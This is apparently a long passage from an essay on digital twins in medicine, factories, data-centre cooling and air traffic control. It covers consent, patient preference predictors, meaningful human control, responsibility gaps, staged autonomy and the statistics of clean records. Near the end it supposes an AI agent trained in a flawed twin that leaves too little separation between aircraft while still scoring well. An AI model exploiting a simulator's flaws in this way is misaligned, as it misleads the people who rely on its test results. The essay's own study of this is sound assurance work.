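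Consent can also become outdated. A patient who let a clinic build a twin to plan her heart surgery did not agree that it could later adjust her drugs. The Delegation calls for consent that patients can revise, withdraw and divide into parts. But Maung and colleagues note that frequent requests for consent exhaust people, and that withdrawing data mid-treatment may make the treatment worse. One compromise is to ask again when the twin gets a new purpose or a new power, but not each time it takes in new data.

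### Braun on controlling one's own twin

Braun (2021), in *Represent me*, examines how far a simulation may represent a person and when this is ethically justified. His main condition is that the person controls the simulation that stands in or acts for her. The violinist has a stronger claim to control a twin that sends the clinic the message "she would choose the milder drug" than a scan of her heart, because the twin expresses a choice on her behalf, while the scan only depicts her.

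Braun fears that without that control, twins could become "illegitimate representations". *Using the Non-Adoption, Abandonment, Scale-Up, Spread, and Sustainability (NASSS) Framework*, a 2023 paper on twins in heart medicine, warns that a patient may not know that her twin no longer represents her, while those who run it use it to watch her or to act for her. Suppose the violinist retires and becomes a grandmother, but her twin still gives priority to her hands. Even if it models her body perfectly, it will keep working towards her old goal unless she can look up that goal and change it.

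In practice, the person a digital twin represents will rarely control it alone. *Digital Twins*, a 2021 paper on personalised medicine and public health, replies to Braun that the organisation that develops or uses a twin will share control and often manage it. A right to correct the twin does little for that person if only the organisation's engineers can make the corrections and nobody obliges them to.

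Control over a twin can also come too late. Someone who learns from her twin that she has a 70% chance of dementia can delete the twin, but she can't forget the number, and her family may already treat her differently. Braun's condition is sensible but incomplete, because patients also need a say in advance about which forecasts a twin makes and who hears them.

### Predicting what an unconscious patient would choose

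The hardest cases involve patients who can't set their aims, give consent or correct their twins. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman who suffers a severe brain injury when her heart stops. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

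In many countries, S's relatives should apply *substituted judgment*, which means choosing what she would choose. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a 2026 paper mainly about children, separates this standard into the factual question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she were able to, and the moral claim that people ought to act on the answer.

Relatives often misjudge what treatment a patient would want. In 2006 Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their representatives, usually relatives, tried to guess their answers. The representatives were right 68% of the time. Earp and colleagues put accuracy only slightly above chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is better, which is when the patient's own wishes matter most.

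A *patient preference predictor* would replace or assist this guesswork. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, a 2026 paper on digital tools for such decisions, the idea goes back to 2007, and Rid and Wendler made a formal proposal in 2014. Researchers would ask many people what treatment they would want in various situations, and record their age, religion, education and other characteristics. A statistical model would then use patterns in this data to estimate what people like S usually want.

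Earp and colleagues propose a personalised version, which they call the P4, in four steps:

1. *Collect material about the patient*, such as emails, medical records and her answers to questions about treatment. Relatives' answers could fill gaps.
2. *Train a language model further on this material.* The model has already learned general patterns from a huge amount of text, and the extra training adapts it to one person.
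3. *Describe the medical situation and ask what she would want.* The model would also predict how she would want others to make the decision, for instance how far to involve her family.
4. *Estimate how certain she would be*, and how strongly she would feel.

They describe the result as a kind of "digital psychological twin". In 2024 they knew of nobody who had built or tested one. Their evidence was indirect. Language models had predicted people's film ratings and survey answers, which is very different from predicting whether someone would want to be kept alive. Unlike other twins, this one would get no new data once S is unconscious, so nothing could correct a mistaken model of her wishes.

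### The case for letting the model decide

Suppose a predictor is right about what 80 of 100 patients would want (an invented figure) and relatives are right about 68. If relatives have the last word and always follow their own guess, 12 more patients per hundred will receive treatment against their wishes, or lose treatment they would have wanted, than if the predictor's answer were followed.

Earp and colleagues want the P4 to assist relatives, but Hubbard and Greenblum, whom they cite, argue that such a predictor should replace the family if it is more accurate and less biased. Relatives might welcome this, since many find the responsibility of deciding very distressing. When researchers told patients that relatives often do not know patients' preferences, only 21.8% still gave priority to involving their family. The others would not necessarily choose a machine, and Earp and colleagues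 had no evidence yet on whether they would.

Some critics object that a predictor relies on the wrong kind of evidence. S might dislike doctors stopping her feeding on the grounds that most young women would want that. The P4 partly answers this objection by using her own words. Critics also say that a machine can't appreciate her reasons, but Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives. If her husband says, "She told me last month that she would never want this," his report counts even if he never understood why.

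S might also have hated the thought of software searching her emails. Earp and colleagues would therefore make the P4 voluntary and ask people in advance. This is a good answer for future patients, but nobody asked S. Earp and colleagues suggest that hospitals at first follow existing law and ethical standards for people like her.

A predictor's accuracy is also hard to measure. Researchers could test it on healthy people, but what someone says about an imagined coma may differ from what she would want in a real one. Relatives' guesses have the same problem, so this is no reason to prefer them. A weakness particular to language models is that they can express a poor guess as confidently as a good one. Earp and colleagues want the P4 to report its uncertainty, which would help only if its uncertainty estimates were reliable.

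Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if S's emails contain evidence of what she would want, people can read it themselves, in context. If they contain none, the model will produce a plausible answer that at best reflects what other people want. This is a serious objection to treating the model's answer as S's own. But a relative can't read 40,000 emails in a week, so software that found the 20 relevant ones would still be useful, and the family could check them.

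Even a perfect prediction of what a patient would choose doesn't settle whether that choice should be followed. For example, a man might always say that he would refuse antibiotics if he developed severe dementia, then develop it, seem to enjoy his days, and catch pneumonia. The model could correctly predict that his former self would refuse treatment. Whether that earlier wish should still bind him is a moral question, and people who agree about the prediction still disagree about the answer.

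### Meaningful human control

Neither an "approve" button nor an accurate forecast guarantees that people are in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers, offered a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. In the same year they also wrote about twins of patients, in Bruynseels, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), *Digital Twins in Health Care*. Their definition of control has two conditions:

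- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons change, its behaviour changes too.
- *Tracing*: its actions trace back to at least one person who designed or operates it, who understands what it can do, and who recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Applied to twins of patients, the conditions lead to a different ranking from one based on who presses the button:

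| Arrangement | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| An insulin pump adjusts doses overnight without approval | Met if it follows the wearer's own target and reacts to falling glucose | Met if she, her doctor or the engineers understand its limits and accept their part |
| A cancer twin recommends the longest survival, and a doctor approves without asking how it chose | Not met for the violinist, because it ignores her hands | Not met by the doctor; perhaps met by the designer |
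| A predictor decides whether S's feeding continues | Met only if it reflects her reasons | Met only if a named person knows its data and error rate and answers for using it |

The pump can be under meaningful control even though it acts by itself, while the cancer twin fails at least one condition for such control despite having a human in the loop. To fix this, the hospital would have to let patients change the twin's aim, since requiring a second signature wouldn't help.

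The definition doesn't specify whose reasons count. Tracking can show whether a twin follows a given set of reasons, but people have to decide which set it should follow. A twin that always chose the cheapest drug would faithfully track a manager's wish to save money, which is a human reason too. The patient's reasons should come first when the choice is between numb hands and a shorter life, but other people have a claim on the money when the choice is between the heart valve and children's mental health care.

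### Who answers for the outcome

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap*. When a machine keeps learning while in use, its makers may be unable to foresee what it will do and its users may be unable to control it, so it seems unfair to blame either. Digital twins fit this description because they keep changing. Burr and colleagues list who might be at fault when a twin's advice harms a patient: the doctor who followed it, the developers, the institutions that supplied the data, and even patients whose behaviour changed the model.

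Someone needs to answer for a decision even when the twin makes no error. If a twin correctly predicts that 95 of 100 patients will survive an operation, five will still die. The widow of one of them may want to know why her husband took that risk and whether he understood it. An insurer can pay her, but she also needs an explanation from someone who could have decided otherwise.

A good reply to Matthias is that a hospital that installs a twin knowing that nobody can fully predict it has made a choice, and its managers can answer for that choice. The reply works best if the hospital records who chose the twin's aim, who accepted each update and who decided which patients it would treat. Without these records, each person involved can blame someone else.

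Putting a doctor's name on every decision is the easiest way to fill the gap, but it can be unjust. Elish (2019) called the result a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 Air France crash, after which much of the blame fell on the pilots. Burr and colleagues use a similar term, "liability sink", for doctors who carry the legal risk of AI decisions they neither understand nor control.

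Suppose a doctor has two hours to approve 60 treatment plans from the cancer twin, or two minutes for each. She can't see how the twin weighs survival against the use of a patient's hands. If the violinist loses the feeling in her hands, the file will show the doctor's signature, although the decision came from whoever chose survival as the aim and allowed two minutes per patient. Those people should answer for it, and the doctor should answer only for what she had the information, time and authority to change.

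### When a human decider makes things worse

Insisting on a human decider can be wrong. Suppose a twin in intensive care adjusts a drug that supports blood pressure, and a good trial finds that 10 of 100 patients die when the twin acts alone and 12 of 100 when doctors must approve each change. These numbers are invented, but they fit what Vaccaro and colleagues found for tasks that the AI did better than people. Patients who want to survive would have no reason to want the approval requirement, and a doctor who insisted on it would be accountable for the two extra deaths per hundred patients.

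This argument is convincing when everyone agrees on the aim and the twin is demonstrably better at reaching it. The right to set one's aims then supports automation, since a patient who wants to live can choose the method most likely to keep her alive. Doctors already treat unconscious patients in emergencies without consent, on the assumption that they want to live, and the same assumption can justify letting a twin choose doses.

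The argument fails for the violinist because nobody can say which drug harms her without knowing what she values. Using the twin to overrule her and add a year to her life would impose someone else's idea of a good outcome, even if its forecast were accurate.

S's case lies between these two. Acting against her wishes would wrong her, and if a predictor had proved better than relatives at identifying those wishes, her relatives could not claim the right to decide just because they know her best. They might still have a claim if she had wanted them to decide, and many people may want that.

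A hospital could respect both considerations by following any instructions S had left, including about who or what should decide for her. If she had left none, a relative who disagreed with a well-tested predictor would need evidence, such as a letter or a conversation, and a named doctor would be responsible for the decision. While serious doubt remained, the feeding would continue for an agreed period, because the hospital can stop it later but can't reverse her death. But until someone has tested such a predictor on medical choices, its output is weak evidence, and the hospital would do more good by asking patients about their wishes while they can still answer.

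## Giving a twin more freedom, and taking it back

The case for letting an intensive-care twin choose doses by itself was based on the assumption that a good trial had shown it did better than doctors. A new twin has no such results. Its owner can gather evidence by giving it freedom in stages, and take that freedom back when the evidence no longer applies.

### Five stages

The drug factory's twin, which sets the temperature of the fermentation tanks, could go through the following stages. The figures are invented.

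| Stage | What the twin does | What the factory needs before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Calculates adjustments that nobody carries out | Forecasts within 0.5°C of an independent thermometer, in summer and winter |
| Advice | Proposes adjustments, which engineers make if they agree | Batches with the advice do at least as well as batches without it |
| Acting with approval | Makes an adjustment once an engineer approves | Errors so rare that review costs more than it saves, and successful drills of the stop button and fallback |
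| Acting within narrow limits | Changes the temperature by up to 0.5°C without asking | A long clean record, checked against laboratory samples |
| Acting more widely | Changes it by up to 2°C, in more tanks | Continued audits to stay at this stage |

Silent running is cheap and safe, but it tests the twin's forecasts better than its decisions, because the only results available are for the temperature the engineer chose. The advice stage can provide results for the temperatures the twin recommends, if the batches that get advice are chosen at random and the engineers normally follow it. If they follow only the advice they already agree with, the results partly measure their own judgement.

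The factory also has to decide in advance what sends the twin back down:

| Event | Immediate response | What restores the twin's freedom |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails | That tank goes to its safe standard temperature | The new sensor agrees with a second one for a day |
| The average error over a week passes 0.8°C | Every adjustment needs approval again | The corrected model forecasts a fresh set of batches well |
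| The plant changes, for example with a new strain of bacteria | The twin runs silently for the affected tanks | It climbs the stages again for those tanks |
| The supplier delivers a new software version | The new version runs silently while the old one keeps control | It does at least as well as the old version over the same weeks |

A twin should move down a stage automatically, because a delay leaves a possibly unreliable twin in control. A person should decide when it moves up, preferably someone whose budget does not benefit from the move. The factory also needs enough staff for the lower stages. If the error alarm sounds at 3:00 on a Sunday and all 20 tanks need approvals, someone who still knows how to run a tank has to be there.

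### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a twin fails in a share p of its decisions, and each decision is independent of the others. The probability of n decisions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is the reason the factory needed about 6,000 clean adjustments to show an error rate below 1 in 2,000. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 decisions, and the time this needs varies enormously:

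| Twin | Decisions | Time to reach 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Controls a cooling plant every five minutes | 288 a day | 104 days |
| Adjusts 20 tanks once a day each | 20 a day | About 4 years |
| Advises a town on its yearly flood evacuation | 1 a year | 30,000 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the twin needs roughly 47,000 decisions. Restarting the count from zero after a failure undermines the test unless someone has first found and fixed the fault. A twin with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 decisions has a 5% chance of a clean run of 30,000. If its owner allows ten separate attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%.

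Successive decisions are rarely independent. Five minutes after one cooling decision, the weather, sensors and software are nearly the same, so a twin that got the first decision right will probably get the next one right too. If conditions change only once a day, 104 days amount to closer to 104 tests than 30,000, and the upper bound is about 3%. A record from June to September also includes no decisions made in winter.

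The rule counts only failures that somebody notices. If the factory's checks detect half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The record also covers only one version of the twin working within one set of limits, so 30,000 good adjustments of up to 0.5°C are weak evidence about adjustments of 2°C.

### Rare and grave decisions

After ten years without an error, the evacuation twin could still have a failure rate as high as 26%. (For such a small n, the exact formula gives a smaller upper limit than 3/n.) No town could wait long enough for the record to justify letting the twin order evacuations alone. The same is true of most decisions that are rare and serious.

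Such a twin can still be given autonomy on other grounds. The Maeslant barrier had no record of storm closures when it opened, and its designers relied on calculations and tests of its separate parts. The town could do some of this, for instance by checking the twin's river forecasts against a gauge every hour. But that would not test whether the twin is right to move 50,000 people, some of them hospital patients who might not survive the journey.

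Simulation could partly make up for the shortage of cases. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin that can run a single sector of airspace about 50 times faster than real time. At that speed, 30,000 half-hour exercises would take less than two weeks. But users still have to set up emergencies such as radio failures and cabin decompressions by hand, so the exercises would include only emergencies that somebody had thought of.

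A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let u be the share of real situations that a simulator leaves out or gets badly wrong. The real failure rate is then

(1 − u) × (failure rate in the situations it covers) + u × (failure rate in the others).

If u is 1%, the real failure rate could be as high as 1% even after a perfect score in simulation. That is 100 times the target of 1 in 10,000. Lowering this limit requires evidence about u from the real world, which more simulated runs cannot provide.

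Simulation is much better at finding failures than at ruling them out. If the evacuation twin sends everyone over a bridge that floods first, one simulated run is enough to reveal a fault that might otherwise take decades to appear. The town can also use simulations to rehearse the fallback. For the evacuation itself, approval remains the sensible stage as long as there is time for it.

### Google's cooling systems

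In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced software that recommended settings for the cooling plant in Google's data centres. Managers decided whether to follow the recommendations, which cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). In 2018 Google announced that the software was controlling the cooling directly at several sites. The software used current data from a particular plant to predict the effects of actions and choose among them, although *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) does not call it a digital twin.

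The plant's operators had prompted the change. They told the developers that the recommendations had taught them useful practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but took too much work to carry out.

Every five minutes the software took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature, and the software chose the combination that used the least energy within the safety constraints. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

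- *Before an action*, the software discarded options in which it had low confidence. It checked the rest against the operators' constraints, and the plant's local controller then checked them again against its own.
- *During operation*, the system monitored itself for violations and kept up constant communication between the cloud software and the plant.
- *After a fault*, it switched automatically to a neutral state and made the change gradually. Conventional rules could take over, and operators could override the AI at any time.

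The local controller's check is probably the most valuable of these, because it could block a forbidden setting even when the neural networks were wrong. The confidence estimate offers less protection against drift because it came from the software itself.

When Google removed the approval step, it also narrowed the range of settings the software could choose, accepting smaller savings. The improvement over the historical baseline was 12% when direct control began and about 30% after nine months. The earlier 40% may have been measured against a different baseline, so the gap does not show how much the narrower limits reduced savings.

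Requiring approval could also have reduced the energy savings. In winter the software saved energy by producing colder water than usual, which surprised an experienced operator. An operator who had to approve that setting might have refused it.

Nine months of five-minute cycles make about 78,000 decisions at one site. If the decisions were independent and none had failed, the rule of three would give a failure rate below about 1 in 26,000. But outsiders can't apply the rule here, because Gamble and Gao, who worked on the system, report its savings but not how often it fell back to the conventional rules or an operator took over.

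DeepMind and Google later tried the approach at two other facilities with the equipment company Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in these live experiments. The baselines differ from Google's, but the smaller savings are a reason to start a twin at a low stage in each new plant, whatever it achieved in the last one.

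### Project Bluebird

Air traffic controllers also make frequent decisions, with much more at stake. Pepper and colleagues describe the airspace twin built by Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The twin covers the upper airspace managed from the London Area Control Centre and draws on records of more than 20 million flights. Controllers never know exactly how fast an aircraft will climb or when its pilot will respond, so the twin generates a range of plausible flight paths. The AI agents that train in it give instructions only to simulated aircraft.

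In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave two of these agents a version of the exam that NATS trainees take on their five-month basic course. One, Hawk, follows rules its developers drew from expert interviews. The other, Falcon, searches for the most efficient safe set of flight plans. Each agent controlled three half-hour exercises while instructors watched and wrote reports, which a separate assessor used to decide the grades. A pass requires a satisfactory grade in every area.

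| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Hawk improved because its developers learned from the reports what to fix. For example, they changed its rules so that it detected conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position in good time.

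Both agents failed on safety, although they always kept aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft safe even if no more follow, regardless of the wind or how slowly a pilot responds. The assessor noted six cases in which Hawk had not ensured this, and one unsafe instruction.

Both agents would have had a clean record if the instructors had only counted lost separations. That would have proved little, because three clean exercises are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% per exercise. The instructors learned more from the same 90 minutes by judging the safety margins as well as the outcomes. Their judgement is reasonably consistent. When at least seven instructors scored each of 19 recorded runs, the average rank correlation between their scores was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. They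 agreed about agents as well as they did about human trainees.

In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview for the air traffic industry body CANSO, NATS's research lead, Richard Cannon, attributed one agent's failure to limited processing power. The team had restricted how far ahead the agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam. Cannon considered the underlying design sound. He may be right, but controllers would need the agent to plan well at the speed of real traffic.

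The latest results are preliminary. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to watch both agents run a simulated sector. The display showed which other aircraft each agent took into account, along with Falcon's plans. It helped the controllers diagnose mistakes, such as Hawk treating an aircraft as a problem when it was catching up with another at only 12 knots. They found Falcon's plans harder to take in. They often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling, and lost trust in an agent that repeated a mistake.

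NATS also planned to try silent running on live traffic in 2026. Under the plan Karp and Iannotta describe, flight data would leave the operations room through a one-way link, the agent would instruct digital copies of the aircraft, and researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. The test would depend heavily on the twin, because once the agent turns a digital aircraft that the real controller leaves on course, only the twin can estimate where that aircraft would have gone.

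NATS's *Project Bluebird* describes agents that could help and "potentially advise" controllers, who would keep a central role under the project's current aims. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, consider two arrangements. In one, the controller runs the sector and accepts or rejects an agent's recommendations. In the other, the agent runs the sector and the controller supervises and intervenes. They warn that supervision alone could erode controllers' skills. In the UK, a controller has to control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified, so if agents handled all the traffic, the controllers meant to take over from them would soon no longer be qualified to do so.

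An air traffic controller qualifies for a particular sector, and the qualification lapses without recent practice. A twin's permission to act could likewise cover one plant and expire unless new tests renew it.

So far the technology's practical uses are modest. NATS first used it in live recruitment in autumn 2025, to assess applicants to become controllers (NATS, 2026). In the United States, the aviation regulator FAA switched on a planning tool around Washington in September 2026. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, the tool is meant to reduce delays, and FAA staff are supposed to review its suggestions before anyone acts on them. In May, the FAA's head had said that three competing suppliers had each built a digital twin that represented the airspace at "about a 96% confidence level", as CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026) reported. Nobody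 could use that figure to decide how much freedom to give a twin without knowing what it measures.

### Language models that act through a twin

San and colleagues expect large language models to link operators to digital twins. An operator could type a goal in plain language, and the model would read the sensor data and documents, compare possible actions in a simulator and help turn the chosen action into control commands. Operators would conveniently not need deep knowledge of control engineering, but without it they may be unable to recognise a bad command.

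An industry proposal from February 2026 would put a check between the language model and the equipment. van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, in *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, want an AI agent to propose actions and a digital twin to validate them before anything happens. In a hospital, it might work like this:

1. An engineer asks the agent to save energy overnight.
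2. The agent proposes halving the airflow in theatre 3 at 22:00.
3. The twin checks the proposal against the current state of the building and fixed rules, such as a minimum airflow while a patient is in the theatre.
4. If the proposal passes, separate software sends the command. If it fails, nothing changes.
5. The twin stores the proposal, the rules in force and the state of the building, so that investigators can later reconstruct the decision.

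van Schalkwyk and Whiteley want the same situation always to produce the same validated action. A language model may answer the same request differently on two evenings, so fixed rules have to limit what its answers can do. They also call for an emergency stop, a fallback to simpler control, and autonomy that increases in steps. They give no thresholds for moving from one step to the next. They write that digital twins already do this kind of work in hospitals, factories and power plants, but offer no error rates, and the lead author works for XMPro, a company that sells such software.

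A fixed rule protects because it holds however convincing the agent's reasons sound, but it can fail when the twin's information is out of date. Suppose surgeons start an emergency operation in theatre 3 that is not yet in the schedule. The twin treats the theatre as empty and passes the agent's proposal to change the ventilation. The agent cannot catch the mistake because it got its information from the same twin. The surgical team's own switch, wired to the ventilation, would still block the change.

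Under the proposal, engineers could also change a rule once and apply it to every agent. That would prevent some agents from running on outdated rules, but a mistake in the new rule would reach all of them at once.

### Who checks the twin?

If a twin checks the agents, someone has to show that the twin is accurate enough for that. The most detailed attempt comes from Project Bluebird. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) uses an assurance case, a written argument that divides one broad claim into narrower claims, each with its own evidence and assumptions. The broad claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses.

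Pepper and colleagues compared the twin's predictions for descending Boeing 737-800s with a week of real flights. The average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, against 1,009 for a standard industry model. The twin is clearly more accurate, but whether it is accurate enough depends on its use, and there are no detailed published standards for digital twins or machine-learning models in air traffic management. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have assured the twin. Their case covers using it to train and test agents, but not the safety of live operations.

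Checking the twin and the agent separately may not be enough. Pepper and colleagues consider it unclear whether to assure them separately or jointly, because the combination may behave in ways that neither does alone. Suppose the twin's aircraft climb slightly faster than real ones. An agent trained there for thousands of hours may learn to leave too little room between aircraft, and it will still score very well in the twin. Its developers could find the problem by testing the agent on recorded flights that were not used to build either system, and then by running it silently alongside the controllers.

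A second twin could check the first, but it would need checking too, and it would repeat the first one's errors if both learned from the same data. The checking has to end with measurements of the physical counterpart and with people who decide how much error they can accept. For the Bluebird exam, the college's instructors suggested that a simulated aircraft could be off by up to 2.5 nautical miles or 500 feet without changing the conflicts in an exercise. In the least accurate of the three exercises, 92% of the aircraft met that standard, and the team examined the rest by hand.
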